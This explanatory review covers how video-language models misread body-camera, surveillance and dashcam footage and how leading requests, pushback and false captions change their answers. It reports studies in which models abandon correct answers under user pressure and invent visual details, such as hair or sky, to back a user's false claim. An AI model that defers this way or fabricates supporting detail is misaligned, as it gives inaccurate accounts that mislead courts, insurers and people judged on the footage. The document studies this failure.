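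Gupta and colleagues found a similar error rate by a different method. They had people check each statement in AI captions of 359 one-minute clips from Chicago's police oversight office. In single-pass summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL, 86% of statements were accurate, an error rate of about one in seven. Even a mostly accurate summary can omit the event that a case depends on. Qwen's summaries included only about a quarter of the important events, half as many as Gemini's, according to two AI judges.

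### Footage that people cannot read either

Some footage doesn't show enough to answer a question about it. For *Visual Timelines of Police Encounters in Body-Worn Camera Footage* (2026), Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues had people label 428 ten-second windows from 15 incidents in Rochester, New York. In 19% of the windows, the labelers couldn't tell whether the officer was indoors, outdoors or in a car because of darkness, blur or an obstruction.

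The poor windows were unevenly spread. In this small sample, the footage was too poor for annotators to identify the officer's setting in 27 of the 53 windows with intense, irregular movement. Struggles can produce this kind of movement, and they are often what people later dispute.

The annotators could choose a "low visibility" label instead of guessing, and the researchers trained small classifiers to use it too. The best one identified the setting correctly in 78.75% of test windows. Another reached 88.33% accuracy on the level of activity, but 81% of all the labelled windows showed routine activity, so a program that always answered "routine" would score about 81% on windows with that mix.

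### Fixed cameras

Street and warehouse cameras stay still, but they film from above and often record long periods in which nothing happens. *VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on such footage. The models answered general questions about the videos almost as well as they do for consumer video, scoring within 5.3 points. They scored roughly 9 to 24 points lower than on comparable consumer tests when checking whether a stated event occurred and when finding the time of an event.

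A requester who asks "Did the van hit the parked car?" is asking for something close to checking a stated event. Timing matters too, because a reviewer needs to find the right seconds to check the answer. No model's predicted intervals overlapped with the correct ones by more than 55.7% on average, on the same kind of overlap measure as in the UK test. Bhat and colleagues also point out that multiple-choice tests, which are common in this field, include the correct answer among the options. Scores on such tests probably overstate how well a model would write an account unaided.

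Results on crime footage are less informative. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) asked four small, older models yes-or-no questions about single frames of surveillance video, such as whether a frame showed fighting. Each question named the type of crime the video was labelled with, yet the most reliable model flagged possible activity in only just over 66% of the videos. Because not every frame was labelled, this figure measures how useful the models are for sorting footage, not their accuracy.

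Asking a model for a conclusion can make its answer harder to interpret. MIT News' *Study: AI could lead to inconsistent outcomes in home surveillance* describes a 2024 experiment that showed GPT-4, Gemini and Claude real videos from Ring home cameras. Although 39% of the videos showed a crime, the models nearly always said there was no crime or gave an ambiguous answer. They still recommended calling the police for 20% to 45% of the videos. The researchers suspected that the companies had restricted what the models could say about crime. If so, the answers reflected company policy as well as the models' reading of the footage. Those models are now old, but the same difficulty remains when someone asks a model whether an assault took place instead of who touched whom.

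### Camera movement, partial views and cuts

Overall scores don't explain why a model fails. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) altered videos in controlled ways to isolate particular abilities. Three of their tests are especially relevant to evidence.

In one test, people and eight AI models had to say whether the camera was panning left or right, tilting up or down, or zooming in or out. People were right 98% of the time. The models scored between 13.7% and 24.3%, when guessing would give 16.7%. A model that can't recognise camera movement, which is common in body-camera footage, may confuse it with movement in the scene. When an officer steps forward, the person in front gets larger in the picture, and a model could report that this person advanced on the officer. The models also did badly at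 detecting lane changes in driving videos, which an insurer would need them to get right when reviewing dashcam footage. Their F1 scores were 14 to 31, and they tended to answer that the car had stayed in its lane.

Another test blacked out most of each frame and showed the missing parts in the frames that followed, so the whole scene appeared within a short time but never all at once. On questions about the order of events, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% to 8%, while people kept 97% of their correct answers. The models could answer that they couldn't tell, so some of the drop may reflect caution rather than wrong descriptions. Real footage poses a similar problem when an arm is visible in one frame and the object it is holding appears only in the next.

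The researchers also shuffled frames, mixed scenes and cut out several seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 30.6% of these changes, while people detected 97%. The same model noticed 91.3% of changes within the picture, such as an added object or altered colours. In a related test, the researchers removed a meaningful action and asked for a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro described only what was in the remaining footage 38% of the time, compared with 78% for people. If someone has trimmed a clip before review, a model may miss the cut and describe what would normally have happened in the missing part.

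### Why better prompting cannot restore a lost signal

Sethuraman and colleagues distinguish between information that a model never encodes and information that it encodes but later overrides. To tell the two apart, they trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal representations of one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If a probe can predict the answer from the representations at a given stage of the model, the information is present there.

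A probe choosing among four options for camera movement was right only 39.3% of the time at the vision encoder, against 25% for guessing, and did no better at later stages. A probe for whether a video was running forwards or backwards was right 73.1% of the time at the encoder but only 51% to 53% of the time in the late layers of the language model, where guessing would give 50%. The model had encoded the direction of time and then largely lost it. The researchers also classed the models' agreement with users' false claims as this kind of failure.

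The difference determines what a better request can achieve. Let $f(V)$ be the encoder's output for the video $V$. The language model receives this output and not the video itself, so for any request $R$ and answer $y$,

$$P(y \mid V, R) = P(y \mid f(V), R).$$

Suppose the officer steps forward in one recording and the man steps forward in another. If the encoder produces the same output for both, the model is equally likely to report that the man advanced in either one. Rewording the request can change that probability, but only by the same amount for both recordings. A leading request could therefore make the model more likely to report that the man advanced without making the report any more informative.

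An encoder rarely loses a signal so completely. The probe's 39.3% is above chance, and a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complex form. Researchers also can't inspect Gemini or GPT models in this way, so the explanation may not hold for them.

Changing the input can help even when rewording the request does not. In one control test, the researchers divided a picture into four parts. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 40% of questions correctly when the parts appeared one after another, and 76% when all four were in a single image. A reviewer could similarly crop a clip, sample more frames or place several frames side by side. In systems that let the model choose its own frames, asking it to look more closely can also help, because this changes the input $V$ as well as the request $R$.

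### What the newest models change

Most of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced. The police-action test, the Chicago captions and the controlled video tests used models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-VL. The UK test used models from early 2026, and the newest model in the fixed-camera test was GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the results cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

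*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did test those models, but on text and still images. Its 544 questions involve tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly, while individual people got 90.8% of a subset right. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a stricter score estimates how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each. On the vision questions, GPT-6.2 Astra's stricter score was 90.2%, Gemini 4 Neon's was 77.3% and Claude Fable 5.2's was 62.4%.

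Progress has been fast. The previous Claude Fable version scored 30.5% on the same measure, and GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9%. Princeton Engineering states that models have not substantially improved at analysing real body-camera video, but the models it names are too old to show whether that is still true in late 2026. Today's models would probably beat the 77% on police clips, but by how much is unknown, because better reading of clear photographs may not carry over to footage of a struggle in the dark.

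Perception is still the models' main weakness. Across all 18 models tested, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image. The most common mistakes involved position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and counting (23%), and the models repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell by only 3.1 points on vision questions, compared with 42.4 on mathematical and algorithmic ones. This is consistent with the model often lacking the visual information it needs, but the researchers didn't test its visual encoder directly.

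Running the same request several times can expose some errors, but on average about half of the shortfall in the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. A second model may not catch those errors. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, the eight models tested before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra all failed the same 16% of items on all three runs. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) analysed the failures of 24 models on visual tasks and found that the largest causes were missing a decisive visual cue and misidentifying a person, object or role. When at least five models failed a task, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. If two models give the same account of a dark clip, they may have misread the same detail.

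## How a leading request changes a video model's answer

A requester can lead a model by including a claim in the first request, as in "The officer saw him reach for his waistband. Is that right?" The requester can also ask a neutral question, get a correct answer and then push back with "No, he reached. Look again." Keita and colleagues' body-camera system, which answers officers' questions about footage, could allow both.

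Pushback lets researchers watch a model give up an answer it had right. Zhou, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery in Motion*, measured this with the misleading susceptibility score,

$$\text{MSS} = \frac{N_{C \to I}}{N_C}.$$

$N_C$ is the number of questions a model first answers correctly, and $N_{C \to I}$ is the number of those answers that become incorrect after misleading pressure from the user. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and then changes 20 of those answers to incorrect ones under pressure scores 25%. The 20 questions it first got wrong don't count, which keeps most ordinary errors out of the score. A few remain because a model that guesses can be right by luck the first time and wrong the second, even without pressure.

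If the first request already contains a claim, researchers have no earlier answer to compare with the model's response. They have to run a neutral version of the request separately, or count how often the model accepts false claims.

### Pushback after a correct answer

Zhou and colleagues tested nine versions of six models on ViSE, a set of 367 videos with 6,367 multiple-choice questions. They used seven kinds of pressure, six of which came in the user's reply to the model's first answer. In the seventh, which they call mimicry, the first request contained a misleading cue.

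| Pressure from the user | Average score | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong disagreement | 33.5% | 7.6% to 58.0% |
| Rejects the correct answer | 30.9% | 10.3% to 60.5% |
| Misleading cue in the first request | 28.7% | 10.3% to 46.0% |
| Endorses a wrong answer | 26.8% | 4.8% to 57.1% |
| Polite hint | 26.5% | 4.2% to 55.3% |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.1% | 2.7% to 59.6% |
| Medium disagreement | 23.9% | 5.1% to 54.5% |

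The choice of model mattered much more than the kind of pressure. GPT-4o mini had the lowest average, at 13.9%, and LLaVA-OneVision the highest, at 52.1%. The overall average was 27.8%, but a few very suggestible models raised it, and five of the nine versions averaged below 22%.

An average can also hide a particular weakness. GPT-4o mini gave up between 7% and 12% of its correct answers under each kind of pushback, but 46% when the cue came in the first request. VideoChat-Flash gave up under 3% after "Are you sure?" and 53% when the user endorsed a specific wrong answer. A test that used only "Are you sure?" would have missed both weaknesses.

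Polite wording offered little protection. The polite hint misled six of the nine models more often than medium disagreement did, and it misled two models more often than strong disagreement did, though by less than one percentage point. In *SWAY*, however, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested six models on text and found that they agreed more when the user stated the claim more firmly. With still images, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, found no consistent order. GPT-4V gave in to 57% of strong demands and 31% of suggestions, while the figures for LLaVA-1.5 were 90% and 99%. Training police officers to ask politely could therefore make a model easier or harder to mislead, depending on the model.

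In Li and colleagues' study, most of the effect came from the user's first objection. Repeating the false opinion for up to five rounds raised the rate by less than five points in the three models they tested this way.

Vulnerability also varied with the type of question. Zhou and colleagues sorted 1,158 questions about 141 videos by type. Questions about what would happen next were the most vulnerable, with an average score of 22.5%, and questions about causes also scored high. Questions about where something took place scored 9.6%. This is a problem for legal work, where people often ask why an officer stepped back or whether a man was about to strike. A recording may not settle such questions, which leaves less visual evidence to keep the model from changing its first answer.

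The ViSE scores are too high to use as estimates for ordinary video because Zhou and colleagues selected videos that a model handled badly. They ran a candidate pool through Qwen2.5-VL-7B and kept the videos on which it tended to accept false corrections and resist true ones. When they repeated the selection with a model from another family, 87.8% of the videos were the same, so the set is hard for more than one model.

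The selection also complicates their finding that larger models resist better. Qwen2.5-VL scored 44.9% at 7 billion parameters and 15.3% at 72 billion (lower is better), but the smaller version's failures determined which videos went into the test. InternVL 2.5, which was not used to select the videos, improved less, from 30% to 21%, as it grew from 8 to 26 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found the opposite trend in the two families of image models they compared.

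Random variation explains little of the result. Taking a majority vote over three runs changed the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score only from 44.9% to 44.7%.

### Invented details that support the new answer

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy*, looked at what models write when they change their answers. Their test set, GasVideo-1000, contains 1,013 questions from public video collections, and two people checked that the videos clearly showed the answers. After a model answered, the user contradicted it with a flat denial, an appeal to authority, or an expression of anger or disappointment.

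Gemini 3 Pro changed 54.8% of its correct answers, measured by the same ratio as the misleading susceptibility score. Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters, changed 71.9%, and LongVU, a much smaller model, changed 28.7%. An appeal to authority worked best on Gemini, while denial and emotional pressure worked better on Qwen.

After a leading request, the two large models changed their answers less often when they answered in their own words than when they chose from a list. Gemini changed 36% of its free-form answers and 74% of its multiple-choice ones. This is mildly encouraging because review reports are written in free form. But the free-form questions came from different video collections, so the format may not explain the gap. Another model, VideoLLaMA3, also did far worse on the free-form questions.

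Models often cited new visual details when they reversed their answers. In one example, Qwen3-VL correctly answered that a person had short hair and added that the video left no doubt. After the user denied this, the model apologised and described "strands of hair falling past her shoulders". In another, it first described an athlete as being indoors but, after the user denied this, reported a clear blue sky behind the athletes. In a third, it attributed its earlier correct answer to poor lighting and motion blur.

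These are selected examples, so they show that models do this but not how often. They matter for evidence because people usually take a specific detail as a sign that someone looked closely. If an officer disputed a correct report on the invented clip, a model that behaved this way might add that the man's elbow bent as his hand moved to his waist. The case file would then contain a description that seems to come from the footage but came from the officer's objection.

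The result can depend heavily on how the developer or police force configures the model. With a standing instruction to rely on the video, Gemini's rate fell to 8.7%, but Qwen's only to 64.0%.

### False claims in the first request

Sethuraman and colleagues put a false claim in the opening request. A user who said they were a video expert described something in the clip and asked whether the description was true. Some descriptions swapped the order of two events. Others changed an action slightly (mincing for slicing), reversed a state (pouring milk out of a bowl instead of into it), or altered an object.

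People rejected 89.6% of the claims in a subset of 400, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9% of the full set. The other ten models rejected between 25.5% and 48.1%, less than the 50% expected from random guessing. Gemini nearly matched people on small differences in action (77% versus 80%) but trailed them by about 15 points on the order of events and on reversed states. The order of events can decide a case, such as a dispute over whether a man raised his hands before or after an officer fired.

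A result below half shows a bias towards "yes", but not its cause. The model may be deferring to the expert, or it may say "yes" to most questions of this form. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that they had no matching set of true claims, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations. If a model accepts 60% of false claims and 60% of true ones, its agreement provides no information about the video. If it accepts 60% of false claims and 95% of true ones, its agreement provides a little.

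Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Caved or Convinced*, included true claims. They inserted two short action clips into a longer background video, then made a twin in which the two clips changed places. A user's statement about which action came first was therefore true for one video and false for its twin, with the wording and the event frames unchanged. If $C$ is the rate at which a model accepts true claims and $S$ the rate at which it accepts false ones, the difference

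$$J = C - S$$

is zero for a model that agrees regardless of the video and one for a model that always follows it.

Five of the nine open models in the study could identify the order of events when nobody suggested an answer, but four of those five accepted false claims 82% to 95% of the time. Molmo2 was the most accurate without a claim, getting the order right in more than 80% of cases, yet it accepted 99% of true claims ($C$) and 87% of false ones ($S$). The likelihood ratio of its agreement, $C/S$, is about 1.1, so a "yes" from Molmo2 is almost no evidence that a claim is true. InternVL3 accepted 77% of true claims and 26% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3.

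These models were small, and the test covered only the order of two spliced clips. But the test shows that a model can defer to the user about something it can see, which a test that uses only false claims can't establish.

Cao and colleagues also separated deference to the user from missing evidence. Their main test used 16 frames spaced 5 to 11 seconds apart, so the samples could miss an event of two to four seconds. When they moved the sampling times so that both events fell between frames, the twins looked identical to the model, and it had to accept true and false claims equally often. Rewording the request can't fix this. Telling the model to trust the user less would make it reject more true claims as well as more false ones. At one frame per second, sampling could miss only very brief movements.

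Cao and colleagues warn that software choosing video frames according to the user's request may select those that support the user's claim.

A claim influences a model most when the picture is hard to read. *PENDULUM* (Rahman, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,003 questions about still images, with no hint, a true hint or a false one. Qwen-VL-Max answered 65% correctly with no hint, 80% with a true hint and 50% with a false one. On puzzle pictures, the hardest images, its answers depended almost entirely on the hint. It answered 43% correctly with no hint, 100% with a true hint and 3% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61%, 98% and 34% on the same pictures. Irrelevant information also affected human examiners most when a print or a bite mark was unclear.

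### Which form misleads more, and what the reasoning reveals

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) compared the two forms directly, using newer models and still images. For each question a model had answered correctly, they asserted a wrong answer, either in a fresh request that contained the question or as a reply to the model's correct answer. The table gives the share of correct answers that changed to the wrong one, averaged over five ways of putting the claim.

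| Model | Claim in the first request | Pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |

Grok resisted pushback far better than it resisted a claim in the first request, and Claude did the reverse. Neither form is generally worse, and a test of one can't replace a test of the other. Each model answered a somewhat different set of questions correctly, so small differences between models are unreliable.

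A plain statement of the wrong answer misled the models most. In first requests, it changed 58% of correct answers on average, compared with 45% for a claim of authority, 30% for a stated belief and 24% for an expression of strong confidence. The plain statement still had the largest effect when each kind of claim was worded differently, but the order of the other three was less clear. Incident reports consist mostly of plain statements. "The subject reached for his waistband" could therefore influence a model more than "I'm certain he reached", although the second sounds more forceful.

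All five models wrote out some reasoning before answering, but this reasoning rarely exposed a suggested answer, for instance by describing the image correctly before drawing the wrong conclusion. When a model accepted a suggested claim, it usually did so in both its reasoning and its answer, according to AI judges whose verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators. The rates of acceptance in the reasoning and in the answers differed by only 1.4 percentage points on average when the claim came first. A supervisor who checks the reasoning behind a report that repeats a suggestion will therefore usually find an argument supporting the report.

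Islam and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning produces its answer, using three models and the cases in which they had given way to every kind of claim. They replaced the model's altered reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written before the user made any claim, left the claim in place, and let the model answer again. This corrected 79% of the wrong answers on mathematical problems with diagrams, but only 31% on medical images of diseased tissue. Mathematical answers depend on a chain of steps, while the medical questions called for a more direct judgement of an image. Deciding whether a dark shape is a hand seems closer to the medical task, so preserving the model's earlier reasoning might not help much.

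The study's most alarming figure also came from the medical images, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned its reasoning in 95.7% of cases when users pushed back. But these were yes-or-no questions, and Claude had at first answered only 94 of 150 correctly. If it got about a quarter of the answers from the images and guessed the rest, more than half of its correct answers were lucky. Dropping a lucky guess does not mean the model abandoned visual evidence, because the guess was not based on any. For a court or an insurer, the practical fault is then the first answer, which should have been that the image did not show enough for the model to tell.

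### Claims written on the video

Lawyers and insurers often add captions or labels to video exhibits. This text can lead a model even if the request is neutral. In the earlier notation, its claims are part of the video $V$ instead of the request $R$.

*VisualTrust* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 5,063 cases, each with three versions of a video: one without a caption, one with an accurate caption and one with a caption containing a single false fact. The question was always about the recorded scene. Average accuracy was 90.1% without a caption, 98.5% with an accurate one and 51.9% with a false one. When the false caption was added, 42.8% of the answers that had been correct without a caption changed to the caption's false answer, and only 0.6% changed to another wrong answer. If the captions had only distracted the models, the new errors would have been spread more evenly.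 Models almost never switched to the same false answer when the caption was accurate.

False captions were most likely to change a correct answer when they were about events, which is also what legal disputes tend to be about. When the false fact concerned whether something happened, finished or succeeded, 72% of correct answers changed, compared with 29% for the identity of an object or place and 8% for the general subject of the video.

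Zhu and colleagues also read the reasoning of three models. Depending on the model, the reasoning cited the caption as evidence in 75% to 100% of the changed answers they sampled, compared with 4% to 5% of the answers that stayed correct. When the reasoning for a changed answer mentioned the conflict, the model explained it away 86% of the time, for example by reinterpreting what an object was or when something happened. The 86% figure covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often noticing a conflict helps.

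### What happens inside the model

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, the position that will produce the next word draws information from earlier tokens, and numbers called attention weights set how much each one contributes. The weights add up to one. If $a_i^{\,l}$ is the weight on token $i$ in layer $l$, the share that goes to the video is

$$\alpha^l = \sum_{i \in V} a_i^{\,l}.$$

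Sethuraman and colleagues compared the video's share under neutral and leading prompts in three versions of small Qwen models. In a typical neutral prompt, they asked how many people were in the video, while in a typical leading prompt, they stated that three children were running and asked whether the model agreed. The leading prompts lowered the video's share in every layer of every model.

In the instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow users' requests, a leading prompt made almost no difference to the video's share in the first six layers. By layer 27, close to where the model settles on its answer, it lowered that share by about 15 percentage points. Averaged over all layers, the fall was about 5 points in the instruction-tuned models and 2 points in the base model, which had not had the extra training.

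Stronger suggestions reduced the model's attention to the video more. In a related experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the video received 24.6% of the attention at the first word of the answer after a neutral prompt, 21.6% after a weak suggestion, 20.1% after a strong one and 11.8% after an assertive one.

The same experiment tested whether the video still affected the output. Sethuraman and colleagues gave the model a real video and then random visual noise, and compared the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

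$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability of word $y$ with the real video and $Q(y)$ its probability with noise. The formula compares the two probabilities for each word and gives most weight to the words that are likely with the real video. If the model would answer in exactly the same way whether it received the video or the noise, the divergence is zero.

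The divergence between the model's answers with the real video and with noise was 1.98 for a neutral prompt and 0.10 for a prompt that implied an answer. For a sense of scale, suppose the model could answer only "yes" or "no" and gave "yes" a 90% probability with the real video. Using natural logarithms, a divergence of 1.98 would mean that noise cuts that probability to about 8%, while a divergence of 0.10 would mean that noise cuts it only to about 72%. In the second case, the model would probably say "yes" with either the real video or noise, although the video would still make some difference. A blank video gave a similar result, with the divergence falling from 4.27 to 0.48.

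These figures come from one small model. The prompts implied an answer through a familiar sequence, such as cutting food before cooking it, rather than through the false expert claims. The figures also cover only the next word, so they can't show how much of a full report would stay the same if the video were replaced with noise.

There are other reasons to treat the attention results as only suggestive. The neutral and leading prompts asked different kinds of question, and counting people may require more attention to the video than agreeing with a statement. A model can also gather visual information in its early layers and pass it on through other tokens, so low attention in later layers does not necessarily mean the information is lost. Sethuraman and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational and say researchers would have to block or restore the attention to show that low attention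 causes the wrong answers.

Experiments on other models give the explanation some support. Li and colleagues made image models less sycophantic by increasing the attention their upper layers paid to the picture. Zhou and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's internal states under leading and neutral prompts, then subtracted it while the model was answering, which sharply reduced the misleading susceptibility scores. In both cases, changing the model's internal processing changed its behaviour, which would not be expected if the two were only correlated. Visual information may also be easier to override than text. Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, found that models were markedly more sycophantic about images than about text.

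### Why training rewards agreement

Developers usually train chat models partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the chat model to give answers that the second model scores highly. If people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them over a correct one that doesn't, this process rewards agreement. Li and colleagues consider this the main reason language models are sycophantic, citing research by Sharma and colleagues that found such a preference in the comparison data.

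Rewarding agreement is sometimes right, because users often correct a model when it is wrong, and a useful model accepts those corrections. But a mistaken correction can use exactly the same words as a justified one. With video, only someone who watches the recording again can tell them apart, and a person who rates many answers may not have time to do so.

Instruction tuning seems to make models more likely to accept false claims. Sethuraman and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The 7-billion-parameter base model rejected 37.8% of the false expert claims, and its tuned version rejected 29.1%. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the figures were 32.4% and 25.7%. Tuning made almost no difference on a separate test of whether models notice unexpected changes in a video, so the extra errors may be specific to claims from users.

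But the base models still accepted more than 60% of the false claims. These models had not gone through preference training, so it can't be the whole explanation. One plausible cause is that a base model learns to continue text in a way that fits what came before, and "yes" fits after a sentence that says there are three children. The comparison also can't separate the effect of preferences from the effects of the other things a model learns during instruction tuning.

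This account fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that models gave in about as often when told that the user would never see the answer. Training can make a model tend to agree whether or not anyone will read its answer.

### Police footage, insurance claims and newer models

No published study seems to have tested leading requests on police or surveillance footage, and none of the studies described here used insurance claim video. Mustafa and Husain's UK test measured ordinary errors, not the effect of leading requests. The tests of leading requests mostly used web clips and recordings of household activities. Sethuraman and colleagues' test of expert claims came closest in one respect, because it used first-person video, but the people in it were doing things like preparing food. Tang and colleagues say that their results may not represent surveillance footage.

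The effect could well be larger on police footage, because false hints misled models most on hard images and police footage is often hard to read. It could also be smaller, because a police force can choose a resistant model and give it standing instructions, which made a large difference for Gemini 3 Pro. The size of the effect in casework is unknown because it has not been tested directly.

Another limit is the age of the models. ViSE covered GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old. In the video tests, the newest model given pushback was Gemini 3 Pro, and the newest given false captions were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

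Models have improved at neutral tasks. *No Place to Hide* (2026), a test of whether models describe things that are absent from a video, found noticeable progress among models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. But a model that perceives video more accurately isn't necessarily harder to mislead. In Zhu and colleagues' test, Seed 2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash were almost equally accurate without a caption, at 93.4% and 92.5%, but a false caption changed 46.8% of Seed's correct answers and 26.5% of Gemini's. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most resistant of the 11 models, and 23.4% of its correct answers changed.

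## What a shifted report does to the person who decides

People who rely on an AI report, such as jurors, police supervisors and claims handlers, may never see the request that produced it. The sentence "The subject reached for his waistband" can be much weaker evidence after a leading request than after a neutral one, but its wording is the same in both cases.

### How a lower threshold weakens a report

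A decision threshold is how strong the evidence must look before a reviewer reports that something happened. In *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, the criminologist William Thompson (2023) worked out what happens when a fingerprint examiner's threshold drops.

Thompson starts from the formal test for task-irrelevant information described earlier. A suspect's confession is irrelevant by that test, because two prints from the same finger should look just as similar with or without it. But a confession changes which answer seems likely to be right, so an examiner hesitating between "identification" and "inconclusive" may accept less similarity than usual.

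Thompson's model treats each comparison as producing a score for how similar the prints seem. He fitted it to a large study of fingerprint examiners by Ulery and colleagues. On a scale where scores for pairs from different fingers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, scores for pairs from the same finger have a mean of 3.52 and a standard deviation of 1.54. The two groups overlap, so any threshold produces some errors. The examiners in the study reported an identification for scores above 2.97, an exclusion for scores below 1.21, and an inconclusive result for scores in between.

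For a threshold $t$, the likelihood ratio of a reported identification is

$$LR(t) = \frac{P(\text{score} > t \mid \text{same source})}{P(\text{score} > t \mid \text{different source})}.$$

At the examiners' own threshold of 2.97, the ratio is about 500. It falls to about 250 at a threshold of 2.75 and to 38.7 at 2.0. Calculating directly from the published means and standard deviations gives about 430, 230 and 37, so the steepness of the fall is more reliable than the exact figures. The ratio falls this fast because examiners already identify most true matches, so lowering the threshold adds few correct identifications, while false identifications start close to zero and increase many times over.

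Thompson then modeled a very simple legal system with the examiner and one eyewitness, who picks out 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. If the witness and the examiner both identify the suspect, the court convicts. If the witness identifies the suspect but the fingerprint result is inconclusive, the chance of conviction is 50%. Otherwise, the court acquits. When the identification threshold drops from 3.0 to 2.0 and the exclusion threshold drops by the same amount, the conviction rate for guilty suspects rises from 62.4% to 74.4%, while the rate for innocent suspects almost quadruples, from 1.6% to 6.3%. Thompson presents these rates as illustrations, since real courts hear much more evidence and little is known about the thresholds examiners use in casework.

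### The same shift in an AI reviewer

Suppose an AI model scores each clip on how strongly it seems to show a reach, and reports a reach when the score is above its threshold. Real video-language models may not contain a single score like this, but the simplification makes the effect easy to calculate. In this invented example, the mean score is 0 for clips without a reach and 2 for clips with one, and the standard deviation is 1 for both groups. One clip in five really shows a reach, so the odds of a reach are 1 to 4 before anyone reads the report.

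| | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a reach when there was one | 50% | 84% |
| Reports a reach when there was none | 2.3% | 16% |
| Likelihood ratio of a "yes" | 22 | 5.3 |
| Probability of a reach after a "yes" | 85% | 57% |

The last row comes from multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio, 1/4. With the higher threshold, 22 × 1/4 gives odds of 5.5 to 1, or 85%, and with the lower one, 5.3 × 1/4 gives about 1.3 to 1, or 57%.

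If a neutral request leaves the threshold at 2 and a leading request lowers it to 1, a reader who doesn't know about the leading request will still believe the 85%. That reader expects about 15 of every 100 reports that describe a reach to be wrong, when 43 are. A published accuracy figure won't correct the mistake if the developer tested the model only with neutral requests. Thompson makes the same point about fingerprint studies, whose error rates apply to casework only if examiners use the same thresholds in casework as in the studies.

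Adding 1 to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 1, so the arithmetic is the same whether the model requires less evidence or reads every clip as more reach-like. A leading request does more damage if it also makes the model rely less on the video, because the scores for clips with and without a reach then move closer together. If clips with a reach had a mean score of 1 instead of 2, a "yes" at the lower threshold would have a likelihood ratio of only about 3.2.

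A lower threshold does make a "no" more informative. With the threshold at 2, the model misses half of all reaches, so a "no" only halves the odds that there was one. With the threshold at 1, a "no" divides those odds by 5.3. If an officer asks the model to confirm a reach and it still reports none, that report is therefore useful to the defence, provided the defence knows what the officer asked.

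Many European forensic examiners avoid a threshold by reporting how strongly the evidence supports each account instead of giving a yes or no. Thompson thinks this could reduce bias, but warns that an examiner who hears about an eyewitness might still overstate the strength of the evidence. A model that is told about an eyewitness could also overstate it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A report can also mislead because of where its content came from. Let $W$ be the officer's written account, $Y$ the AI report, $H$ the hypothesis that the man reached and $A$ the alternative that he didn't. Someone who has both documents should combine them as

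$$\frac{P(H \mid W, Y)}{P(A \mid W, Y)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(A)} \times \frac{p(W \mid H)}{p(W \mid A)} \times \frac{p(Y \mid H, W)}{p(Y \mid A, W)}.$$

The last fraction includes $W$ because the model read the officer's account before it wrote the report. If the model repeats whatever the officer wrote, it reports a reach with the same probability under $H$ and $A$. The fraction is then exactly 1, so the report adds no evidence.

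A reader who thinks the model worked from the footage alone will instead give its report the likelihood ratio of 22 from the neutral test. Suppose, as before, that the officer's account raises even odds of a reach to 4 to 1, or 80%. Multiplying by 22 then raises the odds to 88 to 1, or about 99%. The correct figure is still 80%, because the only evidence is the officer's account, which the reader has counted twice.

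Forensic scientists worry about the same mistake. Dror gives the example of a DNA examiner who knows that an eyewitness has identified the suspect. The court then hears the identification twice, once from the eyewitness and again through the examiner's conclusion. The repetition may be harder to notice when it comes from an AI. Mustafa and Husain warn that event labels can make a contested police account look objective. They add that police hold the footage, the AI reports and the logs, which defendants and complainants see only if someone discloses them.

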